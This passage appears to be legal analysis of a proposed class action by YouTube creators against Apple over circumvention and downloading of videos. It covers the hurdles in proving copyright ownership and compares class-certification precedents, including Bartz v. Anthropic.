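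The proposed class makes this harder by including "creators and/or rights-holders". If a creator sold the rights to a video, the creator and the buyer could both belong to the class, and a court would have to decide which of them Apple injured.

The creators could include unregistered videos because they sued for circumvention, but those videos lack the legal presumptions that registration can provide. When a work is registered within five years of publication, courts presume that the copyright is valid and that the facts in the certificate, including who owns the work, are correct. Without registration, the creators may need contracts, raw footage or testimony to prove ownership, and Apple could demand that evidence for each disputed video.

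Judges have refused to certify copyright classes because each claim requires its own evidence about ownership and infringement. In a 2013 case that the Football Association Premier League brought against YouTube, a New York judge called copyright claims generally "poor candidates for class-action treatment". Judge James Donato, who sits in the same district as Judge Seeborg, took a similar view in *Schneider v. YouTube* (2023).

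The creators have an easier case in some respects, because they do not have to prove that Apple infringed anything and they accuse it of getting every video in much the same way. But ownership would still have to be decided individually.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a more encouraging precedent for them. In July 2025, another judge in the district, William Alsup, certified a class of owners of books that had come from two pirate libraries. He limited the class to books with a standard identification number and a timely copyright registration, so the parties could check a list of files against public records. YouTube also gives every video an identifier, but no comparable public record shows who owns the copyright.

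The creators could respond by limiting the class to channel owners who made their videos themselves and whose videos appear in Apple's download records. That would avoid many ownership disputes, but it would also exclude many people and reduce the damages.
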